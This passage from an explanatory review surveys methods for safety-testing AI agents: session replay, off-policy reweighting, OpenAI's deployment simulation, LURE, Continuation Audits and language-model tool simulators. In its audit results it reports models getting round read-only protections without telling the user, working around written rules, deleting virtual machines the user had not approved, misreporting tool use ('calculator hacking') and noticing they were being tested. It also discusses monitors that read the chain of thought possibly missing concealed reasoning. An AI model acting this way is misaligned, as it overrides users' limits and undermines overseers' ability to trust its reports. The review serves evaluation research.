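*Firefly* acknowledges that an agent on a valid but unexplored path will receive an error, but argues that this seldom matters. In successful runs, about 24% of calls departed from the reference path, so other routes can succeed. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls departed from it in a major way, which the paper takes as evidence that most of the errors came from calls that were wrong anyway. However, the same pattern would appear if the errors had caused some of the failures, because an agent that tries a sensible but unrecorded call, receives an error and then fails also adds to that 66.8%. Running a sample of the rejected calls on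 the real tools would help to separate the two explanations.

The choice of language model also affects the scores. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both the lookup and the grading raised the average success rate by 4.2 percentage points, while using a larger Qwen model lowered it by about 1 point. Because the model changed in both roles at once, the experiment does not show which change was responsible. The improvement from training remained with both replacements, so comparisons within one setup seem more reliable than the absolute scores.

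For a safety tester, the trouble would start earlier, with the choice of tools. *Firefly* accepts only servers that keep no memory between calls, need no login and meet several other criteria. Of roughly 3,000 servers, 240 passed. These restrictions make the lookup much more reliable, because nothing the agent does can make a stored response out of date. But they also exclude mailboxes, private file stores and company databases, the tools an agent could do the most damage with.

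### Responses that depend on earlier actions

Tools that do change things need a different kind of cache. *TVCACHE* gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file with the command `cat foo.py`, edits the file, and reads it again with the same command. A cache keyed on the command returns the old text the second time, just as the replayed server returned the old folder listing.

*TVCACHE* avoids this by using the whole history of calls as the key. It stores earlier runs as a branching graph in which each node holds a call, its result and sometimes a saved copy of the sandbox. The second read of foo.py has the history "read, edit, read", so it cannot match the first read. On the shared server, the listing after a deletion would also have its own entry.

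When the full history of calls has no match, *TVCACHE* finds the longest opening part that has one. If it has a saved sandbox for that point, it copies the sandbox and runs the remaining calls in the copy. Otherwise, it runs the whole sequence in a new sandbox. So the agent gets a real response even after a cache miss, and any damage stays inside the sandbox.

The system was designed to save time in training, where it answered up to 70% of calls from the cache with no loss in training reward. Those calls came from many attempts by the same model at the same task, which makes repeated histories likely. With a different model, more calls would probably not be in the cache. A tester with a sandbox can run those calls there, which takes longer but doesn't reduce accuracy. This isn't possible with only a recording of someone else's server.

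Even an identical history of calls does not guarantee an identical state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps such as phone, email and music. They reran the saved code from 71 failed agent runs in fresh copies of AppWorld. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the difference came from the printed expiry times of login tokens. In four cases, though, the database contents differed even though the output and test results matched, so a tester who compared only transcripts and scores would have missed the discrepancy.

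In another case, two reconstructions of one run passed every check but later behaved differently. Liu and Lu logged out of an account in each copy and then tried a login token from earlier in the run. The token still worked in the first copy and could add a playlist, but the second copy rejected it. The first copy had issued 20 different tokens over repeated logins, and logging out cancelled only the latest. The second had issued the same token every time, so logging out cancelled it. A test of whether an agent can keep acting after it loses access would have given opposite results in the two copies.

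### Safety-relevant behaviour that replay loses

Suppose that in the recording, the server refused the agent permission to delete a folder, and the agent stopped. A new agent might retry with administrator rights, change the folder's permissions or schedule a clean-up job under another account. Each workaround needs its own response, which the recording doesn't contain. If every unrecorded call returns an error, a workaround that would have succeeded gets the same result as one that would have failed. The tester can count the attempts but can't tell how far the agent would have got.

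An agent's attempts to repair damage are just as hard to observe. After deleting the folder, an agent might notice the mistake, search for a backup, restore the files and tell the colleague. If nobody deleted anything in the recording, there is no missing folder for the agent to notice or restore. In the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents often carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, but those agents were working on real files and could have noticed the damage.

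Some effects of an agent's actions appear only after the session ends. If an agent deletes the colleague's folder, a program that reads the folder every night may fail hours after the agent has finished. A recording that stopped at the agent's last message would not include that failure, even if the recorded agent did delete the folder.

People's replies are also hard to reuse, because they depend on how the agent asks its question. The recorded user may have written "yes, go ahead" when the agent asked to remove its own temporary files. If the new agent asks to remove everything older than a year, a lookup for similar messages could return the same reply. The agent would then appear to have permission for a deletion that the user never approved.

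### Estimating one agent's conduct from another's logs

Statisticians have studied this problem since before language-model agents existed. Off-policy evaluation uses logs produced by one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how another policy would have performed. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) developed their methods on the system that places advertisements beside Bing's search results. They wanted to know how it would have performed with a different model during data collection.

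Replay alone is enough when the tester knows every link between the changed part and the measured result. To compare image classifiers, for example, a tester can run each one on the same labelled pictures and count the errors. A new classifier changes the labels assigned to the pictures, a known rule scores those labels, and nothing else has to respond. When an agent deletes a folder, however, the result depends on a server whose response the tester does not know.

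The alternative is to reweight the logs. Suppose the old agent deleted the colleague's folder in 20 of 1,000 recorded runs, or 2%, and the tester knows that the new agent would do so 20% of the time in the same position. Each recorded deletion then counts ten times. If five of the 20 destroyed work that had no backup, the estimate for the new agent is 5 × 10 / 1,000, or 5%. In general, the weight of a recorded run is:

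w = ∏ π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t)

Here ∏ is the product over all steps, a_t is the recorded action at step t, h_t is everything the agent had seen by then, and π is the probability that an agent takes that action. The server's probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator and cancel, so the tester doesn't need a model of the server.

The method requires overlap, meaning the old agent must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old agent would never delete the folder, its logs will contain no deletions to reweight, however many times it runs. Gonuguntla points out that this requirement is hard to meet with language models, because an action can be any text and the old model will have given most of the new model's commands a probability close to zero.

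The weights also multiply across a run's actions. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the run's weight is 2^20, or about a million, and one such run can dominate the estimate. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured these ratios on four agent benchmarks. When half of the new agent's actions were random, the ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. In five of six comparisons, plain reweighting ranked the agents in an order that was negatively correlated with the true one.

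Liu and colleagues instead trained a model of the environment on the logs and let the new agent act inside it. The model's rankings of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings. But most comparisons were between five versions of a single agent that differed in how often they acted at random, and the scores measured success at tasks. These experiments don't show whether such a model can predict rare damage that hardly appears in its training logs, which is a much harder question.

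Bottou and colleagues offer a more modest use of logs that suits safety testing well. They discard the runs with extreme weights and calculate how much the discarded runs could matter. Let Y be the harm rate estimated from the remaining runs, and let W be their total weight divided by the number of all the runs. W estimates how much of the new agent's behaviour the logs cover adequately. Apart from sampling error, the true harm rate lies between Y and Y + (1 − W). If Y is 2% and W is 0.7, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 32%. A range this wide suggests that the tester should collect different data, since more of the same data would reduce only the sampling error.

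*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) turns that advice into a procedure. The method runs a limited number of new trials on "audit blind spots", which are situations and actions that are common for the new agent but rare in the logs, and combines the results with the old logs. It improved estimates in two simulated control problems and in a driving study based on Waymo's logs, though none of these involved a language model. The trials still need an environment that can respond to new actions, so the method reduces live or sandboxed testing but does not replace it.

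In the advertising work, Bottou and colleagues also assume that users and advertisers would not have reacted to the change. This is a reasonable simplification over a few hours of advertising data, but much less so for an agent that writes to a colleague and waits for an answer.

### When only the next action counts

A tester can avoid most of these problems by asking less of the recording. OpenAI's single-turn resampling, for example, has a new model write one fresh turn after a real conversation. The argument that replay suffices for such a test has three premises:

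1. The recorded prefix shows the new model exactly what it would see in that position in real use.
2. A grader can tell from the next action alone whether it is unsafe.
3. The recorded prefixes are a fair sample of the positions that the new model would reach by itself.

If all three hold, the share of unsafe next actions is a sound estimate of how often the new model acts unsafely at such points. No tool has to return a result, so there are no cache misses. The test has the same structure as running a new classifier on old pictures.

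Work on recommendation systems supports this reasoning for single decisions. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, proved that a replay method can give unbiased estimates when an algorithm picks one news article for each visitor. However, the guarantee depends on conditions staying stable. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) notes that a news article stays active for between a few hours and two days, and that readers click on it less and less over that time. An agent's prefix can also become outdated, for instance if it mentions a software version that nobody uses any more.

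The argument is weaker for harms that take several steps. Suppose an agent moves the colleague's folder into a temporary directory to tidy up and, 30 steps later, empties that directory. The grader passes both actions because the move is easy to reverse and the clean-up is routine, but together they delete the colleague's folder.

Showing the grader the full history does not solve this, because the prefixes still come from the old agent and so are not a fair sample of the positions the new agent would reach. If the old agent never moved the folder, no prefix has it in the temporary directory. Suppose the new agent would move the folder there in 10% of runs and then empty the directory in 90% of those. It would destroy the folder in 9% of real sessions, but the next-action test would give a rate of zero.

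The same premise can fail in the other direction. A new agent might always make a backup before deleting files. If it is placed in the middle of an old session where nobody made one, it may delete files in a situation it would never have created.

Phone-agent benchmarks have a version of this limitation. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which the model sees a history rebuilt from the reference run, and the evaluator compares its next action with the reference action. Even after a wrong action, the next test position comes from the reference run, so the model never faces the consequences of its mistake or gets a chance to correct it.

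A rate per action also doesn't translate directly into a rate per session. If an agent acts unsafely in 1% of positions and the steps are independent, it will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step sessions, but the figure could be as low as 1% if the unsafe actions all fall in the same few sessions. To find the actual session rate, the tester has to let the new model continue past its first action, which requires something to return results for its tool calls.

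## Restarting real sessions with a new model

A tester can keep the opening part of a recorded real session, called the prefix, and have a new model continue from there. Methods differ in what follows the prefix. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the new model writes a single turn. LURE, a method for testing agents, adds a request that the original user never made. In Continuation Audits, another model simulates the user and the tools for a few more exchanges.

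### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts a model's misbehaviour before releasing it. Call the new model X and the model already in use Y. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
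2. X writes the next turn after each prefix, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new turns for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each category and measure how often each one occurs.
5. If OpenAI releases X, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

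Williams and colleagues write the estimated rate as r(X → Y), where X supplies the responses and Y supplies the prefixes. They write the rate they later observe in use as r(X).

A turn is everything the model does before the user speaks again. In ChatGPT, a turn can include web searches, so even a one-turn test may need working tools. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

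### Forecasting GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chats much better than agent work.

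Eleven of the 20 tracked categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 grader labelled the last turn of each conversation.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that every rate stays where it was under the previous model. The other relies on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers only nine of the categories. The team preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they filed them publicly before seeing the outcomes:

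- The simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption of unchanged rates.
- It would also predict them better than Challenging Prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the simpler forecasts, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

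### How good the forecasts were

A category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any of the prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and Challenging Prompts got 7 out of 10.

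Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad ordering right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

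Some of the individual forecasts show where the simulation helped. The rates are per 100,000 turns:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. Anyone who compared that forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have expected the behaviour to nearly disappear, but it more than tripled.

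To test the first two hypotheses, Williams and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome is under a given forecast. If the forecast rate is p and the observed rate is k, the loss per turn is:

L = −[k log p + (1 − k) log(1 − p)]

The simulation had a lower (better) loss than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower, so the result did not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66). Common categories dominate this average. The simulation's advantage on lying about tools roughly offset its disadvantage on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit.

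Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that changed most. It beat the unchanged-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, the unchanged-rate forecast is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 categories, and a tester can't know before release which categories will change that much.

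The evidence for the second hypothesis is also weaker than it first appears. The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts filed before release, p was 0.13.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. The threshold of 0.003% rests on the assumption that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour at that rate would be expected about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, comfortably more than ten. But there is little evidence that the audit is that sensitive. When the researchers ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment they knew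 of in these releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 as the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so this was a fairly easy test.

### Separating two kinds of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations, which gives the rate r(5.4 → 5.4). Since these prefixes match the model's real use, any gap between this rate and the real one comes from the environment, apart from sampling noise. The gap between r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) comes from the prefixes.

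They report each error as a factor without a direction, so that a rate twice too high and one twice too low both count as 2. Logarithms keep the direction, and the two errors then add up exactly:

log [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4)] = log [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] + log [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the full forecast error. The right side shows the prefix error, then the environment error. A positive term means the estimate is too high.

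Suppose the simulated browser fails less often than the real one, which makes a misbehaviour half as common in simulation. In base-2 logarithms, the environment error is −1. Suppose also that conversations that provoke the misbehaviour are twice as common in the old prefixes as in current use, so the prefix error is +1. The errors sum to zero and the forecast is perfect, although both parts of the simulation are wrong. If an engineer then makes the simulated browser fail as often as the real one, the forecast becomes double the true rate. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the environment is realistic, and a tester needs to check the two errors separately.

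For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, due to prefix error. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have made that behavior look at least eight times too rare. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because their system for generating responses differed from the one serving real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

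The small prefix errors suggest that an old model's sessions can be representative enough for single-turn tests of a new one. But the evidence comes from chats, where the user largely steers the conversation, and from models in the same series. A coding agent's prefixes depend on its own earlier actions, so they could differ far more between models.

User behaviour also shifts while a model is in service. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This may partly reflect OpenAI's changes to the product, but it suggests that testers should take prefixes from the most recent weeks.

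Removing personal details slightly alters the real conversations used as prefixes, and even this can distort the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, suggests that this step may cause false alarms in the fabricated-facts category, and may do so more for one model than for another.

### Comparing one simulation with another

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed how it reports the forecasts. The system card for the GPT-5.6 models compares the new model's simulated rate with a simulated rate for GPT-5.5 on the same kind of prefixes. This removes only the distortions that affect both models equally, as in any test of two models in one environment. The comparison also predicts a relative change, so it is less informative about the absolute rate users will encounter.

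OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 would produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with 40% more in the sexual category and roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It treated a change as significant if p was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two of the reported changes could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on that model's own old conversations to measure the environment error. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

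The fifth step of the method, checking the forecast after release, did not work for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts with the rates it later measured. To check forecasts made by an old system, a developer has to keep that system's graders running.

### Simulating coding agents

OpenAI applies the same approach to its employees' sessions with coding agents. A coding turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so a language model with access to the original session and code supplies the tool results.

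In the GPT-5.5 forecast, 0.01% of turns reached severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the same as for GPT-5.4. OpenAI uses this level for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severity-3 actions than for GPT-5.5. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed increases of a similar size. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and deleted working folders. The agreement between the simulation and the monitoring is the best evidence so far that the method can predict harm by agents, although it comes from one company's employees and a single change of model.

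The latest forecast, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), instead shows an improvement. A simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks produced about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags depend on a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The system card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there, so some of the fall could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. But Astra also did better on several tests that checked its actions, so missed misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

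### Failures too rare to sample

Deployment simulation can find only failures that occur in its sample. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of 1 million conversations includes at least one case is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So a simulation of this size would miss the failure about nine times out of ten. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30 million conversations. If the audit needs ten examples to detect a pattern reliably, as Williams and colleagues assume, the number rises to about 157 million. A popular product could still produce the failure regularly, at ten cases per 100 million conversations.

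Grading errors add to the problem. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 100,000, a million simulated turns will produce, on average, ten false alarms and a tenth of a real case. Someone then has to read all the flagged turns and will probably find no real cases. OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is one case in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests for rarer dangers.

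Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and then reweighting the results to correct for this. This could let testers find rare failures with much less testing, but they have to know roughly which conversations are risky. Oversampling would not help with a failure that depends on a new tool, because no old conversation includes that tool.

### Using public conversations instead

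Outside evaluators cannot see OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the publication of their chats. The researchers had recent models rewrite the last turn of 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use.

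Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for rough comparisons but not for precise claims about risk.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. Given old WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking at roughly its real-world rate, even though the models in the original chats did not do this. So WildChat can reveal a fault specific to a new model.

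It did much worse on the categories closest to agent work. For six of them, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so a model had few chances to misreport a long task.

Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that judgments of concealed uncertainty lost the most accuracy, as expected when the evidence is doubt that appears only in the chain of thought.

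Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, and for those the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri invents high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat contains ordinary chats. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves under pressure, or both scores may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open, and until someone settles it, a good WildChat score is poor evidence that an agent can be trusted with delete permissions.

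### Adding a request to a real session

A tester can write a dangerous situation into a real session instead of waiting for one to turn up in the logs. Ivanov and Africa (2026) do this in *LURE: Live-Usage Replay Evaluations for Reducing Evaluation Awareness*. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes LURE as replaying a real agent session and appending a single request that bears on the model's alignment.

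On the shared server, the prefix could be an hour of real housekeeping, and the added message could ask the agent to free another 100 gigabytes before a backup that night. The agent has a real history of files and commands to work from, and the tester can put the same request to every model. However, the result depends on how the tester words the request and whether it fits what came before. A user who has been fixing a login page would not suddenly ask for a purge of old files. Lim and Neo also note that one added request cannot reveal behaviour that takes several exchanges to emerge.

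### Having a model continue the session

Lim and Neo's Continuation Audits pick up a real coding session partway through and extend it. An auditor model writes the user's messages and the tools' responses, the target model acts as the agent, and judge models score the result. In most other automated audits, the auditor invents the whole situation.

The sessions come from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions with coding agents. Lim and Neo chose 100 that used Anthropic's agent Claude Code and carried no labels for misaligned behaviour, with at most four from any one project. For each session and scenario, a language model picked a natural place to cut it, and the auditor continued from there for up to three exchanges. The judges read the prefix for context but scored only what the target did afterwards, so the original agent's actions did not count against the target.

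Lim and Neo were looking for overeagerness, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for, and used three scenarios:

- GitHub rejects the agent's credentials, and a colleague's working credentials sit in a nearby file.
- The agent has to change a file but finds that it is read-only.
- The user asks only questions, such as why some code is slow, and never requests a change.

With three target models and 100 sessions per scenario, this gave 900 audits. Lim and Neo also repeated the read-only scenario with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions.

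| Scenario | Unwanted behaviour | Cases per 100 audits, by model | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's credentials | Using them | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Read-only file | Getting round the protection | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Read-only file with a written rule | Getting round the protection | 0 to 13 | Kimi K3 |
| Questions only | Editing files | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |

Lim and Neo conclude that each model has its own characteristic weakness. The evidence is strongest for Kimi K3, which edited files in 31 of the question-only audits, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra. With 100 audits per model, the gaps between 87 and 94 and between 1 and 6 could easily be due to chance.

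The written rule had a much clearer effect. Without it, an agent might reasonably take a read-only file for a mistake in the setup. But in one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra found a system flag that blocked changes to the file and recognised it as deliberate protection. It cleared the flag anyway, edited the file and did not tell the user it had cleared the flag. With the rule in place, neither GPT-5.6 Terra nor DeepSeek V4 Pro bypassed the protection in any of the 100 sessions. Kimi K3 still did so in 13. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule and reasoned that it needed "to work around it."

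To check whether the audits still looked real, Lim and Neo had a judge compare 90 of them with real sessions. The judge took the audit for the real one 42% of the time. In the same test, it picked the original sessions that the audits continued 43% of the time, and scenarios that the auditor invented from scratch 29% of the time. These results support the idea that starting from a real session makes an audit look more realistic. However, the 90 audits continued only ten different sessions, and the judge saw the real prefix along with the invented continuation, which made the test easier to pass than one on the continuations alone.

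Kimi K3 remarked that one made-up file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value." In five of the 900 audits, the target voiced some suspicion that it was being tested, though it never stated this outright. One of the 100 original sessions was also flagged for such suspicion.

The auditor also controls how much temptation the target faces. In some of the credentials audits, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials, so it couldn't misuse them. The misuse rate among targets that found them must be higher than the reported 1% to 6%, but the results don't show by how much.

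The scores also depend on the other models involved. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both auditor and judge, and it could have favoured or penalised its relative DeepSeek V4 Pro. All the prefixes came from Claude Code, but none of the targets was a Claude model, so each target continued a session written in another model's style. A target might notice this and behave differently, and the audits didn't check for it. A person who reviewed ten question-only audits disagreed with the judge on three, because the target had changed only comments or documentation. The judge was following its instructions to count any edit, so Kimi K3's 31 cases may include some fairly harmless ones.

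Lim and Neo report that the UK's AI Security Institute has models continue synthetic sessions involving sabotage, and that Anthropic begins some audits from selected internal sessions. A prefix that already contains misbehaviour tests whether a model will go along with it. Lim and Neo use ordinary prefixes, which test whether the model will start misbehaving.

### What each method keeps and invents

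| Method | Kept from the real session | Invented | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Everything up to a user's message | Tool results that the next turn needs | Later turns and very rare failures |
| LURE | The session's history | One request | How often users make such a request, and behaviour that takes several exchanges |
| Continuation Audits | Everything up to the cut | The scenario, the user's later messages and all later tool results | How often the scenario arises, and effects on real files |

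The rates from these methods measure different things. Deployment simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves across ordinary use. A Continuation Audit estimates how often it misbehaves once a particular situation has arisen. For that situation, the two are related by:

P(situation and misbehaviour) = P(situation) × P(misbehaviour | situation)

Suppose an agent meets a deliberately locked file in one session out of 10,000 and gets round the lock 90% of the time. It will then do so in 9 out of every 100,000 sessions, so a deployment simulation of a million sessions would contain about 90 cases, enough for a good estimate. If locked files came up only once in 10 million sessions, the simulation would probably contain none, but 100 Continuation Audits would still reveal the behavior. To forecast how often it would occur, the tester would need to count locked files in real logs. Someone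 would also have to think of testing for locked files first, whereas an audit of ordinary sessions can reveal faults that nobody had thought to look for, such as calculator hacking.

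## Language models that stand in for tools

A test that lets an agent act more than once needs something to answer its tool calls. In Continuation Audits and in OpenAI's simulations of coding agents, a language model answers them. The simplest kind of tool simulator only writes text, without running commands or changing files, so the agent can't do any damage, and a tester can offer the agent any tool they can describe in a paragraph.

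### What a simulator receives and returns

If the agent on the shared server calls a tool to delete the colleague's folder, the simulator receives a description of the tool, the call, and the earlier calls and responses. Some simulators also receive a hidden state with facts the agent has not yet seen, such as what the folder contains or whether a backup exists. The simulator then returns a confirmation or an error. If it keeps an explicit state, it also returns a list of changes to that state.

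Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, write one step of this process as:

(o, Δ) = f(s, a, c)

s′ = Apply(s, Δ)

Here s is the state before the call, a is the call and c is the tool's code. The simulator f produces a response o and a list of changes Δ, and applying those changes to s gives the new state s′. For the deletion, o might be "Folder removed", and the changes in Δ would remove the folder, increase the free space and perhaps add a line to a log.

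Many simulators have neither s nor c and have to infer the current state from only the tool's description and the history. The history rarely determines the full state. If the agent checks whether the folder has a backup and the history doesn't mention one, the simulator has to make up an answer and keep every later response consistent with it.

### Where contradictions enter

*EnvSimBench* tests an easier version of the task, in which each model receives the full state and the tool's real code and only has to work out one step. It contains 400 calls from 167 small software environments, and the correct results come from running that code. Liu and colleagues score the response and the new state separately, and both must match the correct results exactly.

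The seven models tested got the state right 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Turning on the models' reasoning raised the second figure to no more than 25%. The models' responses to calls were often much more accurate than the states they produced. In 50 calls that each changed five values, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right response 45 times but produced the right state only once.

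Exact matching is a harsh standard. In one test, a tool that checks a one-time password had to update five values, including the time of the check. One model identified all five but failed because it got the time wrong by 34 seconds, an error that would rarely matter in a safety test. But values that exist only when the code runs, such as times and generated record numbers, appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so most of those failures need another explanation.

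Some failures came from omitted side effects. When a call should have created a new record, the models often changed existing records but did not add the new one. Among failures on calls with three or more changes, they omitted the new record in 68% to 79% of the cases that required one. A missing record could matter a good deal on the shared server, where a deletion might add a log entry that the agent could later try to erase.

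In other cases, the models followed their general expectations about software instead of the code they were given. One call submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, and a fourth called them duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Another call was meant to mark a task as complete. The state listed the task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already completed. The same model also invented a full analysis of Sony when asked to analyse another company's shares.

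The models made these errors in single steps, with the true state supplied each time. A simulator that works from its own earlier responses doesn't have the true state to correct its errors. If it wrongly reports a task as completed, it may later refuse to assign the task to anyone. The models tested, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

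### Mock tools written in code

A coded mock that keeps state omits a deleted folder from every later listing. If the mock behaves wrongly, a tester can find the faulty line, fix it and rerun the test.

A mock tool handles only the actions its programmer foresaw. If an agent tries to schedule a clean-up job on a mock server without a scheduler, the server can only return an error, whereas a language model simulating the server can write a sensible response. The model can also imitate a hospital database or a set of traffic lights without weeks of programming. This flexibility is especially useful in safety tests, where the most interesting actions are often ones the tester didn't expect.

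Whether tools are coded or simulated also affects grading. Benchmarks such as τ-bench and AppWorld check the final contents of a coded database, because an agent can reach the right result by several routes. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a language model instead infers a "proxy state" from the full record of the run, and a second model judges the outcome. This avoids building a database but requires a consistent record. If one simulated response confirms that a folder is gone and a later one lists it, the record supports two different final states.

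### ToolEmu and its adversarial mode

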